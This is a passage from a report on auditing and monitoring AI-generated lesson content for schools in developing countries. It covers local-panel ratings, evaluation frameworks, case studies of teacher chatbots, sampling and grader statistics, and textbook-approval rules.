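An audit's results depend as much on its categories as on its counting. Trust and colleagues found no multicultural content in 94% of the civics activities, using an American framework that looks for topics such as civil rights and the history of marginalised groups. A Ghanaian or Nepalese auditor would need a different list of topics, and choosing them is a decision about values.

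### Ratings by local panels

Local readers can catch faults that nobody thought to list. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, 19 people rated 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed their disagreements. They were Hausa readers from Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo readers from Kenya, AmaXhosa readers from South Africa and Xichangana readers from Mozambique. One story presented umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. Readers from three communities objected to sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appearing in stories about them. A lone Kikuyu name in an otherwise generic story felt "thrown in". Other stories had no errors but lacked local detail.

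AI graders were a poor substitute for some of these panels. The Xichangana readers gave their stories an average of 24.5, and the AI graders scored them 35 to 45 points higher. With a pass mark of 60, the graders would have approved many stories that the community considered poor. Two of the graders marked the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. The graders' scores closely followed those of the Luo readers, but no grader's scores reliably followed those of the AmaXhosa readers.

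In India, Bhagat and colleagues had 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages mark faults in 540 AI-generated stories. They found at least one fault in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.42 per story. Stories in languages with the least digital text had about four times as many faults as English ones, and most of the increase came from language errors. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary lessons. The requests asked for local customs, heroes and values, which gave the models many chances to make mistakes. Only one person read each story, so some of the marked faults may reflect personal opinion.

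When Bhagat and colleagues turned the faults into direct questions, models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. Models often answered correctly about a custom they had got wrong in a story, so a quiz on local culture would not have predicted these results.

Expert panels can also judge lesson plans. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*, Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025) asked four Ghanaian experts to compare official national lesson plans with ones from an AI planner that asks about local culture. The experts preferred the AI plans and found the official ones more generic. One AI lesson on information security used mobile-money PINs and phrases in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. But the experts had written the requests to the planner themselves, which may have made them generous. Their scores also reached 4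 on a scale that was supposed to stop at 3, so only the ranking of the criteria is much use, and cultural representation ranked last.

One expert noted that using a local language excluded pupils who did not speak it. A panel of only Dagbani speakers might never have raised this. Ochieng and colleagues likewise warn that their 19 readers, all aged 18 to 44, do not cover the range of views in their communities.

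### When an average hides an objection

A ministry still has to turn a panel's ratings into a decision. Suppose it shows a story to 100 parents from each of three communities and approves the story if at least 60% accept it. The numbers are invented:

| Community | Parents | Accept the story |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% |
| B | 100 | 80% |
| C | 100 | 30% |
| All parents | 300 | 67% |

The story passes, although 70 of the 100 parents in community C rejected it. Weighting the communities by population can obscure that rejection further. If A has half the country's people, B 40% and C 10%, the overall approval rate rises to 80%.

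The ministry could instead require 60% acceptance in every community, and the story would fail. But when panels are small, that rule also rejects many good stories. With ten readers per community, a story that 70% of each community would accept has about a 39% chance of falling below 60% in at least one of the three.

It is probably better to treat a low score as a reason to ask what people object to. If parents in community C dislike the story because the family eats pork, the developer can change the meal without harming anyone. But if they object because the girl in the story wants to be an engineer, changing that would take something away from girls, including those in community C. The score would be 30% in both cases.

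### Whose values count

An education ministry has a strong claim to decide such cases because it sets the syllabus and exams, often answers to an elected government, and in many countries already approves textbooks. Without a public decision, the AI company's default applies. In August 2024, Gemini did not produce lesson plans for seven of the Massachusetts civics standards, including ones on elections and protest. Google had reportedly restricted what Gemini could say about elections, but no school authority had decided that pupils should skip those topics.

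Parents can reply that they, not officials, are raising the child. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, protects their freedom to have their children taught religion and morals according to their own convictions. AI also removes an informal check, because parents can read a textbook that comes home but not a chat on a teacher's phone. But parents disagree with one another, and one lesson cannot follow the beliefs of 40 households.

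Teachers know things that parents' groups and officials do not, such as which pupils speak Dagbani, or which pupil has just lost a father and should not hear a particular story that day. This is a good reason to let teachers choose the examples. It is a weaker reason to let them judge contested norms, since a teacher may share the prejudice that an audit is meant to find.

Linguistic and religious minorities have the most to lose from any system based on majorities. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects minority and indigenous children's right to their own culture, religion and language, which supports consulting these groups separately. But a community's representatives may not speak for its women or young people.

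Children rarely sit on panels and cannot vote. From 2015 to 2020, Sierra Leone's government barred visibly pregnant girls from ordinary schools. A West African regional court ruled against the ban in December 2019, and the government lifted it a few months later. An AI tool that matched official policy in 2018 would have told a head teacher to send these girls home. The argument for children's rights is that some protections should not depend on what adults accept. Still, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child lists respect for the child's parents, national values and equality of the sexes among the aims of education, and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

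Some of the conflict disappears if different people decide on different aspects of the content. Teachers can choose names and examples, native speakers can judge the language, and the ministry and teachers can agree on the teaching style. Where groups disagree about norms, the ministry could hear each group separately but refuse changes that would deny children accurate information or equal treatment.

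### Claims of AI neocolonialism in education

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, because foreign companies build the models that African and Asian schools then have to adjust. Adam and Lester recommend equipping teachers to resist "AI neocolonialism". According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of the data used to train AI models comes from Africa and South America.

McKenna and Tshuma draw on the Zimbabwean scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who argues that Africa has long supplied raw information that Europe and North America turned into theory. In their view, AI continues this division by using African names and experiences but foreign ideas of progress. When they asked the four chatbots how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, none mentioned the theory, associated with the historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Only one of 16 answers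 about development mentioned the economist Dambisa Moyo, a well-known critic of aid.

A pupil who relied on these answers would miss an important African debate. But a short, general question is likely to get a conventional summary, and McKenna and Tshuma did not compare the answers with those in the textbooks African pupils use now. The Ghanaian experts found their government's lesson plans less rooted in local life than the AI's, so foreign models are not the only source of generic content. McKenna and Tshuma object when African characters are defined by family and community, but also to a Western picture of people as separate individuals, so it is unclear what kind of story would meet their criticism.

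Acharya and colleagues recommend that Nepal train open models on its own textbooks and cultural archives. Jais's poor predictions suggest that a regional model won't automatically reflect local opinion. The stronger argument for such models is control, since a ministry with its own model could decide for itself whether pupils get lessons on elections.

### Censorship and stereotypes

That power could also be used to keep elections out of lessons altogether. "Poor value fit" could become a pretext for deleting a massacre from history or contraception from biology. An audit can reduce this risk by judging correctness and value fit separately. An auditor might ask for gentler wording, a different example or an older age group, but could not fail an accurate statement on a syllabus topic just because it is unwelcome. The ministry could also publish each deletion with the reason and the body that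 requested it.

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in 1976, after Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. It let Denmark keep the lessons, but held that schools must teach such subjects objectively and critically, with room for different views, and must not indoctrinate. These limits do not stop a government from removing a topic from the syllabus, but anyone can read a syllabus, whereas a hidden instruction to a chatbot may never be discovered.

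An audit that fails every generic example can push even well-meaning developers towards stereotypes, such as putting momos in every arithmetic problem. Bhagat and colleagues therefore count clichés separately from inaccuracies. Their readers complained about a school in Kerala with its own group for Kathakali, a highly specialised classical dance, and about the claim that every South Indian household drinks filter coffee. One reader concluded that the writer was "not from India". Such details could easily pass a check for local examples, because Kathakali does come from Kerala and many South Indians do drink filter coffee.

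A year of lessons in which every African child lives on a village farm is harmful, even if each story would be harmless on its own. Children also need some stories about lives unlike their own, perhaps including the tale of Lily and her magical book. A rule that applies to one story at a time can't ensure this balance. An auditor who reads a whole term's stories together can count how many are set in a village, a city or another country, and ask the developer for more of whatever is missing.

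## Monitoring tools in use: logs, samples and user reports

Before release, auditors can check only the requests that somebody thought to make. Once a content tool reaches schools, teachers write to it in languages nobody tested, ask about textbook editions the developers never loaded, and keep using it after the supplier changes the model. Developers therefore have to keep looking for errors after release, often from another city or country.

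### The four-level playbook

Engineers who build AI tools for poorer countries tend to measure whether the software works, while economists measure whether people's lives improve. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) combines the two approaches. Thirty experts agreed on four levels of evaluation and on the minimum that even a small organisation should do at each level.

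| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system work as intended? | Two or three criteria, at least one on safety, each with a pass mark; expert review of answers to 30 to 50 typical requests |
| Product | Do people start using it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use; conversations with users; experiments with improvements |
| User | Do users think, feel or act differently? | One measure of behaviour and a short survey; a warning sign for harm; a check outside the tool |
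| Impact | Do learning, health or incomes improve? | A comparison with people who don't have the tool; few or no changes of version during the study; data on costs |

Model-level testing covers the whole system, including its data and other software. Testers send requests through the system and compare the results with a "golden dataset" of ideal exchanges. The full procedure also includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

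A small team can manage a set of 30 to 50 requests, but a set that size reliably reveals only common faults. A tool that gets all 50 right could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

### One farming chatbot at all four levels

The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies the levels to FarmerChat, which answers questions about crops, livestock and pests for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Like the users of school tools, these farmers have little money, speak many languages and often cannot check the advice. One of the article's two writers runs Digital Green, the organisation behind FarmerChat, so the account is sympathetic, though it includes some unflattering figures.

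Digital Green found that the model's average recall, roughly the share of the correct material that it produced, was 0.26 on one set of crop questions. Further training raised this to just over 0.5, though recall improved little on some crops. Even with that higher recall, a lesson tool would leave out almost half of what the syllabus requires.

Digital Green found that a long registration process was putting people off, and removing it raised completed sign-ups by 21%. When one phone company stopped charging for the data that FarmerChat used, queries rose by 31%. These findings are useful, but they don't show whether the advice was right. Longer sessions are also ambiguous, since users may stay because they are interested or confused.

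Interviews at the user level suggested that women, who make up 35% of users, were more cautious about FarmerChat because they had little trust in a male-dominated sector. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on its advice, which would count as success at this level even if some of the advice was wrong. Only evaluation at the impact level can show whether farms did better, and the randomised trials for that are still under way.

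A lesson-planning tool could likewise have loyal users who change how they teach and still give them wrong answer keys. A developer who reports only the middle two levels has not tested correctness.

### What the levels say about delivery

IDinsight, a research organisation that also helped to produce the playbook, criticised an earlier version of the four levels, set out in J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues that the levels follow the user of a tool and neglect the people and systems around that user.

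This matters especially for teachers, because they use the tool but pupils are supposed to benefit. A teacher may open the chatbot every day, like it and follow its plans, while the class understands none of the lessons. People who never touch a tool may also change their behaviour. If pupils learn fractions from an AI tutor, for example, their teacher may stop preparing lessons on fractions. Evaluators who follow only the user will miss both problems until a trial finds no gain in test scores, and they will then be unable to explain the result.

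IDinsight recommends process evaluations. Evaluators first write down what each person, including head teachers and inspectors, must do for the tool to work. Then they visit, interview and observe to find out whether this happens, whether the tool fits the school's routines, and whether it could continue with less outside support. IDinsight would start an impact trial only after a satisfactory result, so that nobody mistakes poor delivery for a fault in the AI.

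The April 2026 playbook includes process evaluations, which teams can use at any level. This only partly answers the criticism, because none of the four minimum evaluations requires one. A small organisation could complete the minimum model, product and user evaluations without anyone watching a lesson.

Real projects also don't work through the levels in order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that use AI in health, law and public services, and found that the organisations usually started with whatever worried them most. Some gave users a rough prototype before testing the model thoroughly, because they were unsure whether anyone would want it. That order is riskier for lesson content in schools without books, where users are unlikely to notice errors that earlier testing would have caught.

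### Lesson Genie and the wrong textbook pages

Lesson Genie is a WhatsApp chatbot from the Pakistani company Taleemabad. It writes maths, English and Urdu lesson plans for primary teachers, many of whom teach several grades in one room. According to Burgess, the teacher enters the grades, the subject, and a topic or page range from the government-approved textbook. The chatbot then writes a plan with timings for each activity.

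Taleemabad collected feedback through a WhatsApp group with 17 head teachers, weekly meetings, a rating request after every plan, and software that recorded which features teachers used. In the second week, teachers reported that plans referred to the wrong pages. The page numbers in their textbooks sometimes differed from those the tool used, so a teacher could ask for one lesson and get another. Taleemabad added a feature that lets teachers confirm the match with a photo.

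Teachers could spot this error because they had the book in front of them. The developers would probably have missed it without the teachers' help. A plan for the wrong page can be factually correct, so it would pass a test of the model, and it looks like any other plan in the usage records. But the photo check does nothing about wrong answers in a plan for the right page, and it helps only teachers who have a copy of the book.

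Teachers gave Lesson Genie an average of 3.8 out of 5, and 4.2 for its features for mixed grades. The chatbot asked for the rating as soon as it had written the plan, before the teacher had taught it, so teachers could judge whether the plan looked useful but not whether the exercises worked. Asking a day later, and including a question about whether any answer turned out to be wrong, would probably bring fewer but more useful replies.

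About 200 teachers made 514 plans in roughly 100 days. One expert could have read all of them in a few weeks. If the tool spread to thousands of schools, Taleemabad would have to choose which plans to read.

### Tari and the switch to Kinyarwanda

Rising Academies, an education organisation founded in Sierra Leone, introduced its WhatsApp assistant Tari to 13 teachers and four school leaders at two government primary schools in Rwanda. The developers expected requests in English, the official language of teaching, and mostly for lesson plans, but in the conversation records they saw teachers switching to Kinyarwanda.

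Staff could not tell from the records why the switch had happened, so they went back to the schools and asked. Teachers thought most fluently in Kinyarwanda and wanted help with English words and pronunciation, and some were practising aloud with Tari before their pupils arrived. Rising Academies then built a translation feature and replaced Tari's American-accented voice with a recording of one of the teachers. Between 30% and 40% of conversations now include a request for translation.

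Staff had already noticed on school visits that teachers were uneasy in English, and the logs showed that teachers dealt with this by asking the tool for translations. Translation now features in a third of conversations, so its accuracy needs checking too. A developer who had tested only English lesson plans would know nothing about it, and Burgess gives no accuracy figures for the translations. A teacher who asks for an English word because they don't know it can hardly tell whether the answer is right, and will then teach that word to a class.

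### Shiksha copilot's two rounds of review

In Karnataka, curators check Shiksha copilot's lesson plans before they enter a shared stock. The AI first drafts the learning objectives, and a curator corrects them. The AI then writes an English plan from the corrected objectives and the textbook, and a curator reviews it block by block. A model translates the finished plan into Kannada, and a Kannada-speaking curator reviews the translation. Teachers make their own copies of plans from the shared stock and adapt them.

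Checking the objectives early seems to have been worth the effort. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the AI proposed objectives that covered little more than basic definitions and left out image formation and types of mirror. *Shiksha Copilot* reports that plans needed few changes once curators had improved the objectives. One curator thought that fixing objectives takes an expert, while an ordinary teacher could spot the small faults in the plans.

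Curators changed 314 of 7,744 blocks in the English plans, or 4.1%. About seven in ten of these changes were to formatting, and roughly 92 were to content, or 1.2% of blocks. A plan has about eight blocks, so as many as one plan in ten may have needed a change of content. Some of those changes only clarified an explanation, while others corrected multiple-choice questions with a wrong or repeated answer, a particular problem in maths.

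The Kannada plans needed far more work, almost all of it on the language. In maths, the translation used the word for "uniformity" instead of the one for "symmetry". Curators also replaced English words that the translation had left in Kannada sentences.

The curators' review had found wrong answers, whereas teachers complained about how well plans suited their classes. Teachers marked 85% of plans "very good", 13% as needing improvement and 2% as not meeting requirements. Kannada plans got "very good" less often than English ones (81% against 87%), even after the curators' heavy editing. In interviews, teachers said that plans had no pictures, that "beginner" exercises assumed skills their pupils lacked, and that some examples came from unfamiliar parts of Karnataka. The curators could hardly have known what a particular class was able to do.

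When a teacher did correct a plan on the platform, the change stayed in that teacher's copy and did not reach the shared plan. *Shiksha Copilot* suggests letting corrections spread to later users, as on Wikipedia. This would be an improvement if a curator checked each correction first, since teachers can also change something that was right.

Each plan had only one curator, so the 4.1% measures how much curators changed, not how much was wrong. With a second curator, it would be possible to estimate how many errors both had missed. Suppose two curators check the same 50 plans separately. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second curator found half of the errors the first one found, so probably found about half of all errors, which would make the total about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four. The number missed is probably higher than that,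 because errors that are hard for one curator to see are usually hard for the other too.

### What user reports miss

Nova Escola, a well-known Brazilian education organisation, has an AI assistant that writes lesson plans on WhatsApp. Early versions sometimes invented codes for curriculum skills. Teachers couldn't easily tell, and they didn't look the codes up because they trusted the Nova Escola name. ZenML's *Implementing Production-Ready LLM Evaluations for AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2026), a software company's summary of a talk, presents this as the tool's most serious fault. This kind of fault never produces a complaint. Teachers in a survey by Nova Escola most often named saving time as the main benefit of AI, and looking up codes would use up some of that time.

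A developer hears about an error only if a user notices it and then takes the trouble to report it:

reports = errors × share noticed × share of those reported

These invented figures show what this does to a developer's picture of the tool:

| Type of error | Errors | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the wrong page | 100 | 90% | 20% | 18 |
| Plausible wrong fact | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

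The two errors are equally common, but a developer who prioritizes by number of complaints will spend nine times as much effort on the wrong pages. Learners in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues reported only about 15% of errors, so it may be realistic to assume that learners notice 10% of errors in difficult facts.

Some faults are invisible to any single user, such as a missing topic or a bias that shows only across hundreds of stories. Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that the tool has got worse or that a workshop has taught teachers to look more closely.

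Some developers instead use experts' corrections to measure a model's quality. Fuletra and You describe Intelehealth, a telemedicine organisation that does this with doctors' edits to AI-generated diagnoses. This is reasonable where the user knows the subject and has to record the final decision. It would fail badly with lesson plans. Teachers in Karnataka rarely edited their plans on the platform, so a developer who assumed unedited plans were correct would conclude that more than 98% of the plans were right.

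User reports are still worth collecting, because teachers find problems nobody else can, such as a textbook with different page numbers. But someone also has to check outputs that nobody has complained about, to find the errors teachers cannot see.

### How many outputs to sample

The simplest method is to have software pick outputs at random and experts mark them. If each output has the same chance of being wrong, the chance that a sample contains at least one error is:

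chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of outputs)

For a tool that gets 1% of its outputs wrong:

| Outputs checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 15 | 14% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The size of the school system barely affects how many outputs need to be sampled. If 1% of outputs contain a certain kind of error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the tool has produced 10,000 outputs or ten million.

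A random sample of 300 outputs is enough only for the tool as a whole. If 5% of requests are in one language, about 15 of the 300 outputs will be in that language. If 1% of outputs in that language contain errors, the chance of seeing even one of those errors is 14%. A developer could easily find nothing wrong and conclude that the tool works well in that language. To get 300 outputs in that language from a random sample, the developer would have to check about 6,000 in all.

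It is much cheaper to sample each language separately. For a tool with four languages, that means 1,200 outputs, 300 from each. The developer can then work out the overall error rate by weighting each language by its share of requests. Suppose a language with 95% of requests has an error rate of 1%, and one with 5% has a rate of 10%:

overall error rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The average error rate looks fine, although speakers of the smaller language get ten times as many errors. A ministry should therefore ask for the error rate in each language as well as the average.

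Samples can also be too small when results are broken down by grade and subject. Nova Escola at first used automatic graders to check 2% of its lesson plans each day, but this left too few in each grade and subject for stable daily figures, so it raised the share to about 80%. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of outputs checked more than on the percentage, so a 2% sample would be ample for a million plans but would contain only 20 plans out of a thousand.

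Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If experts find three errors in 300 outputs, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they would need to check roughly 2,300 outputs from before the change and 2,300 from after it. Few projects can pay experts to read that many lessons.

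One teacher in Karnataka created 159 plans, while most made two or three, so a random sample of plans could include a dozen from the same teacher. Such a sample correctly estimates the share of plans with errors. To find out how many teachers have received a plan with errors, a developer should pick teachers at random and check the plans each one received.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

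Automatic graders can read far more outputs than experts can, but they make mistakes, and when most outputs are correct the false alarms pile up. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. The grader catches 70% of the wrong ones and also flags 5% of the correct ones:

| | Outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Correct | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
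| All | 10,000 | 630 | 9,370 |

The grader flags 6.3% of outputs, more than three times the true error rate, and only 140 of the 630 flags (22%) are real errors. A newspaper that reported "6.3% of AI lessons wrong" would therefore be badly mistaken. A developer would also be mistaken to switch the grader off because most flags are false, since experts who read the 630 flagged outputs will find 140 errors, whereas 630 random outputs would contain about 13.

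The developer can work back from the flags to the true rate if experts have measured how often the grader is right:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.063 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, as it should.

The formula is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developer assumes that the grader flags 5% of correct outputs but it actually flags 4%, the formula still gives an estimate of 2% when the true figure is 3.5%. If the grader actually flags 6%, the true figure is 0.5%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 correct outputs that experts have marked. Graders can flag more correct outputs in one language than in another, so the developer needs to measure the rate separately for each language.

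A more reliable method doesn't depend on knowing the false alarm rate. Experts read all 630 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 9,370 others. They find 140 errors among the flagged outputs and would expect to find about two among the 300, which suggests some 62 errors in the whole unflagged group and about 202 in total. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true total could be from about 150 to 360. But the estimate is based on errors that experts found themselves, and the unflagged sample shows what kind of mistake the grader misses.

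Nova Escola now runs four graders on its lesson plans and measures their agreement with experts separately for good and bad plans. The graders check whether the curriculum skills match the request, the learning objectives are suitable, the activities go into enough depth, and the title fits the content. Curriculum match has the lowest pass rate, and the team has made it the priority for improvement. None of the four graders checks every fact, so plans with good scores could still contain wrong facts.

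### Re-testing after a change

Any change to a tool can introduce new errors, whether it is a new model from the supplier, a reworded standing instruction, a new textbook edition or an extra subject. Google, for example, introduced a new model partway through its trial in Sierra Leone. Nova Escola runs its graders on test requests whenever an engineer proposes a software change, and the team looks at the results before accepting the change.

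The most informative comparison sends the same requests to the old and new versions. Suppose a developer tries 500, with these invented results:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 479 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 4 |

The new version makes 10 errors instead of 15, but six of the 10 are new, and the improvement is small enough to be chance. If the six new errors are wrong answers in exam questions and the 11 it fixed were trivial, pupils would be better off with the old version. The developer should read the six before deciding whether to release the new version, and can then start with a small share of teachers.

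The set of test requests should grow over time. After teachers reported the wrong pages, Taleemabad could have added requests from several textbook editions to its tests, so that it would notice if a later update brought the fault back. Digital Green is extending its tests to more crops, languages and places.

Suppliers can also change a model without renaming it, so it makes sense to repeat a few test requests every week even when nobody has changed the tool itself. The share of outputs that a grader flags is a weak signal of such changes. In the example above, if the true error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged outputs would rise only from 6.3% to 7.6%. A new model with a different writing style could cause the same rise through more false alarms. Nova Escola's daily graders had not caught a major decline by the time of the talk, possibly because there hadn't been one.

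When a developer changes the grader, the old catch rate and false alarm rate no longer apply. Nova Escola therefore still uses the model it calibrated its graders with, even though newer ones are available. If the supplier retires that model, the experts have to start their marking again.

Re-testing content is much quicker than repeating a trial of learning. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends running one impact evaluation once the product is stable, then comparing each new version with the last in smaller experiments. A new full evaluation is due when the users, the product or the way people use it has changed a great deal. For example, a chatbot that began with maths for city schools and now teaches science in villages would need one, because both the product and its users have changed. The smaller experiments often measure something quick,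 such as how long pupils use the tool. That works only if the quick measure correlates with learning, which developers have to test during the first evaluation.

### Keeping records without exposing teachers and pupils

All these methods depend on storing teachers' questions and the answers they get. A teacher may type a pupil's name, describe a child's illness, or send a photo of an exercise book with a name on the cover. In Sierra Leone, Google asked for parents' consent before its trial and used software to remove personal details from the pupils' chats before analysing them.

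Removing names from chat logs does not always make them anonymous. If only one teacher in a district writes to the chatbot in a minority language, anyone who knows the district can guess who it is. But deleting too much detail hides the chatbot's errors about local people and places from reviewers.

Who can read the records matters as much as deleting them. Tari's records contain teachers' requests for help with their English, and Burgess stresses that teachers spoke openly about their difficulties only after staff had made them feel safe. If school inspectors could read the records, teachers would soon stop asking the questions that most need checking. A developer could give a ministry error rates and examples with names removed, and withhold individual conversations from anyone who makes decisions about a teacher's job.

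Privacy also conflicts with the need to correct mistakes. A developer who deletes every link between plans and phone numbers cannot warn the teachers who received a faulty plan. The developer can instead keep a separate list of only each plan's number, its version and the recipient's phone number, and delete it at the end of the school year. Reviewers of lesson content do not need to see that list.

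### Copies that nobody can recall

Even a developer who knows whom to warn may not reach every copy. Lesson Genie's plans work offline once a teacher has downloaded them, which helps where internet connections are poor. Many plans in Karnataka end up on paper because some schools accept printed plans and others require handwritten ones. Teachers in Tanzania must keep lesson plans on paper, and those in a project Burgess describes copied AI-written plans by hand. Materials that seven teachers prepared in one district also reached teachers in two other districts.

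Correcting the plan on the server does not change the copies teachers already have. Shiksha copilot's users mostly planned a whole term at once, so if a curator finds a wrong answer in the third week, most of the affected teachers have no reason to open the tool again until next term. By then they may already have taught the lesson.

The developer has to send out corrections. A short WhatsApp message could give the plan's number, the wrong sentence and the right one, so that teachers can correct a paper copy with a pen and forward the message to colleagues who have the plan. This works only if every plan has its number and date in the text, where they will survive printing and copying by hand. Teachers will stop reading corrections if they get one for every minor error, such as a misplaced comma, so it is better to send them only for wrong facts, wrong answers and anything dangerous.

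Corrections will never reach every downloaded copy, so errors do the least harm if they are caught before the first download. For a plan that thousands of teachers will use, a second curator is probably a better investment than a fast correction service.

### What monitoring costs

Expert time is usually the largest expense. If a marker needs ten minutes per output, 300 outputs a month in each of four languages take 200 hours a month, somewhat more than one full-time job. Manual rounds at Nova Escola used to take one to two months each. When two experts marked the same plans, they agreed on some criteria less often than they would have by tossing a coin, so the team had to rewrite the criteria and start again. With 29 staff, six of them in technology, the organisation took about a year to get four graders into regular use.

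Automatic grading is cheaper, but it can cost more than the tool it checks. If a tool costs $7,200 a year to answer 7.2 million requests, using a stronger model to grade every answer at a hypothetical one cent each would add $72,000. Grading 300 answers a week in each of four languages would cost about $624 a year. Nova Escola limits its costs by writing plans with a cheap model, grading them with a stronger one, and running the grading overnight at a lower price.

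Many organisations lack the staff to set any of this up. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* attributes this to expensive commercial software and the difficulty of hiring and keeping engineers, and recommends that donors pay for shared services and free software. IDinsight and Project Tech4Dev already offer non-profits part-time technical staff. Native speakers who know the syllabus are harder to share, because someone who marks outputs in Kannada can't do the same for a tool that works in Krio.

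Cost can also decide who gets which features. Philanthropic grants paid for Shiksha copilot's curators and AI use, and the organisation behind it let only "power users" generate entirely new lesson plans, partly to keep spending predictable. As a side effect, this helped oversight, because the plans other teachers received were mostly ones curators had already read.

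## Rules and contracts: who must find and correct an error

Monitoring costs money, and a developer short of funds may stop unless someone has the power to require it. A law, a ministry's policy or a contract can give that power, though a contract binds only the parties to it. A national strategy states what a government hopes to do, and guidance from an international body is advice. Schools may ignore any of these, so a written rule is weak evidence of what happens in a classroom.

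### Textbook approval in Nigeria

Many governments have reviewers read printed books before schools may use them. In Nigeria, publishers submit manuscripts to the Nigerian Educational Research and Development Council (NERDC), which checks them against the national curriculum. Until 2026, NERDC's approval was enough to let a book into classrooms, though state ministries could choose materials for their own schools (Adebumiti, 2026, *Between education standard and its transparency*).

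The federal government then announced a stricter system, to start in September 2026. According to Nairametrics' *FG introduces national textbook ranking system to improve quality in schools* (2026), committees of subject experts will rank the approved books, and schools may use only a limited number of the highest-ranked ones.

For the first round, publishers had from 8 to 19 June to submit books for four school years, according to TVC News' *NERDC opens 2026 textbook assessment calls for submissions*. Books the council had already approved had to go through assessment again. The council expected to finish by 31 July, six weeks after submissions closed, which was an ambitious target in a country with more than 200 publishing houses. Publishers pay 1,500 naira a page for assessment and 750,000 naira a title for ranking, according to Olaitan's *NERDC slashes textbook assessment, ranking fees*,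 so they pay 1.05 million naira for a 200-page book.

Enforcement has been much weaker than the rules. Adebumiti reports that unapproved books often reached schools through corruption. In one recent case, a mother posted a video about a story in her five-year-old's English textbook, in which an old man burns a dog's nose with a hot iron because it failed to guard the meat. She alleged that the police summoned her and that the publishers' lawyers threatened her. It is unclear whether NERDC had approved the book. Anyone with a copy could at least see the story she objected to, whereas a parent who objects to a chatbot's story may have no evidence to show.

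Correcting a printed book is slow and expensive. Under the new Nigerian policy, textbooks should last four to six years, so a mistake that reviewers miss could stay in use for that long. In Texas, reading and maths materials that the state produced for its public schools need thousands of corrections, from typos to copyright problems. Edison (2026), in *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions*, reports that hundreds of schools use them. Texas can afford these corrections more easily than most countries could. Because every school has the same text, officials there can list every error and work out how much it will cost to fix.

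### Why reviewers cannot approve every AI-written lesson

Textbook approval depends on the text staying the same between the review and the lesson, but a content tool writes its text after the teacher asks for it, often for a lesson the next day.

There are also far too many answers to assess. If 20,000 teachers each send a tool ten requests a week, it writes 7.2 million answers in a school year. At one page per answer, NERDC's assessment fee would be 10.8 billion naira. Reading the answers at ten minutes each would take 1.2 million hours, or about a year's work for 700 people.

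A council could test a sample and approve the tool as a whole, but it would have to retest after every change.

### Four ways to organise the checking

The cheapest rule for a ministry makes the teacher responsible for every output. It is also the default, since AI companies disclaim responsibility for accuracy. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, leave users to judge an answer's accuracy before they use or share it. theTeacher.AI in Sierra Leone works this way. The operator pays nothing for the checking, but a teacher who checked ten answers a week for ten minutes each would spend 60 hours a year on it. Where teachers have no book to check answers against, the rule mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

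Alternatively, a central body can approve a fixed library of AI-written material. The Federal Ministry of Information and National Orientation's *NBTE, Commonwealth Of Learning Validate 12 AI-Generated eBooks* (2026) reports that Nigeria's National Board for Technical Education did this for a diploma in science laboratory technology. Experts from nine polytechnics and four of the board's own quality officers checked 12 e-books against criteria including technical accuracy, completeness and fit with the curriculum, and the board approved them all. The announcement gives neither the cost nor the number of mistakes corrected, so it is hard to tell how demanding the review was. As a rough guide to the price, NERDC charges 300,000 naira to assess 200 pages.

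Schools that use a library share the cost of one careful review. The library fails if the reviewers are rushed, or if the syllabus changes and nobody repeats the review. Teachers who can't find what they need in it may also turn to a free chatbot.

A developer can also let the tool write new answers but confine it to approved sources. For FHI 360's chatbot in Madagascar, officials review the training modules once, and the chatbot can then answer any number of questions from them. This costs more to run because the software sends module passages with each question. To take hypothetical prices, if that raised the cost of a request from 0.1 to 0.5 US cents, 7.2 million requests would cost $36,000 instead of $7,200. FHI 360's pilot was too small to show what the approach would cost or how well it would work nationally.

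A tool that draws on approved sources can still use an outdated module or the wrong passage, or make a mistake of its own, such as a wrong sum in an exercise that isn't on any approved page. Refusing to answer questions the sources don't cover is safer, but teachers who get many refusals will probably go elsewhere.

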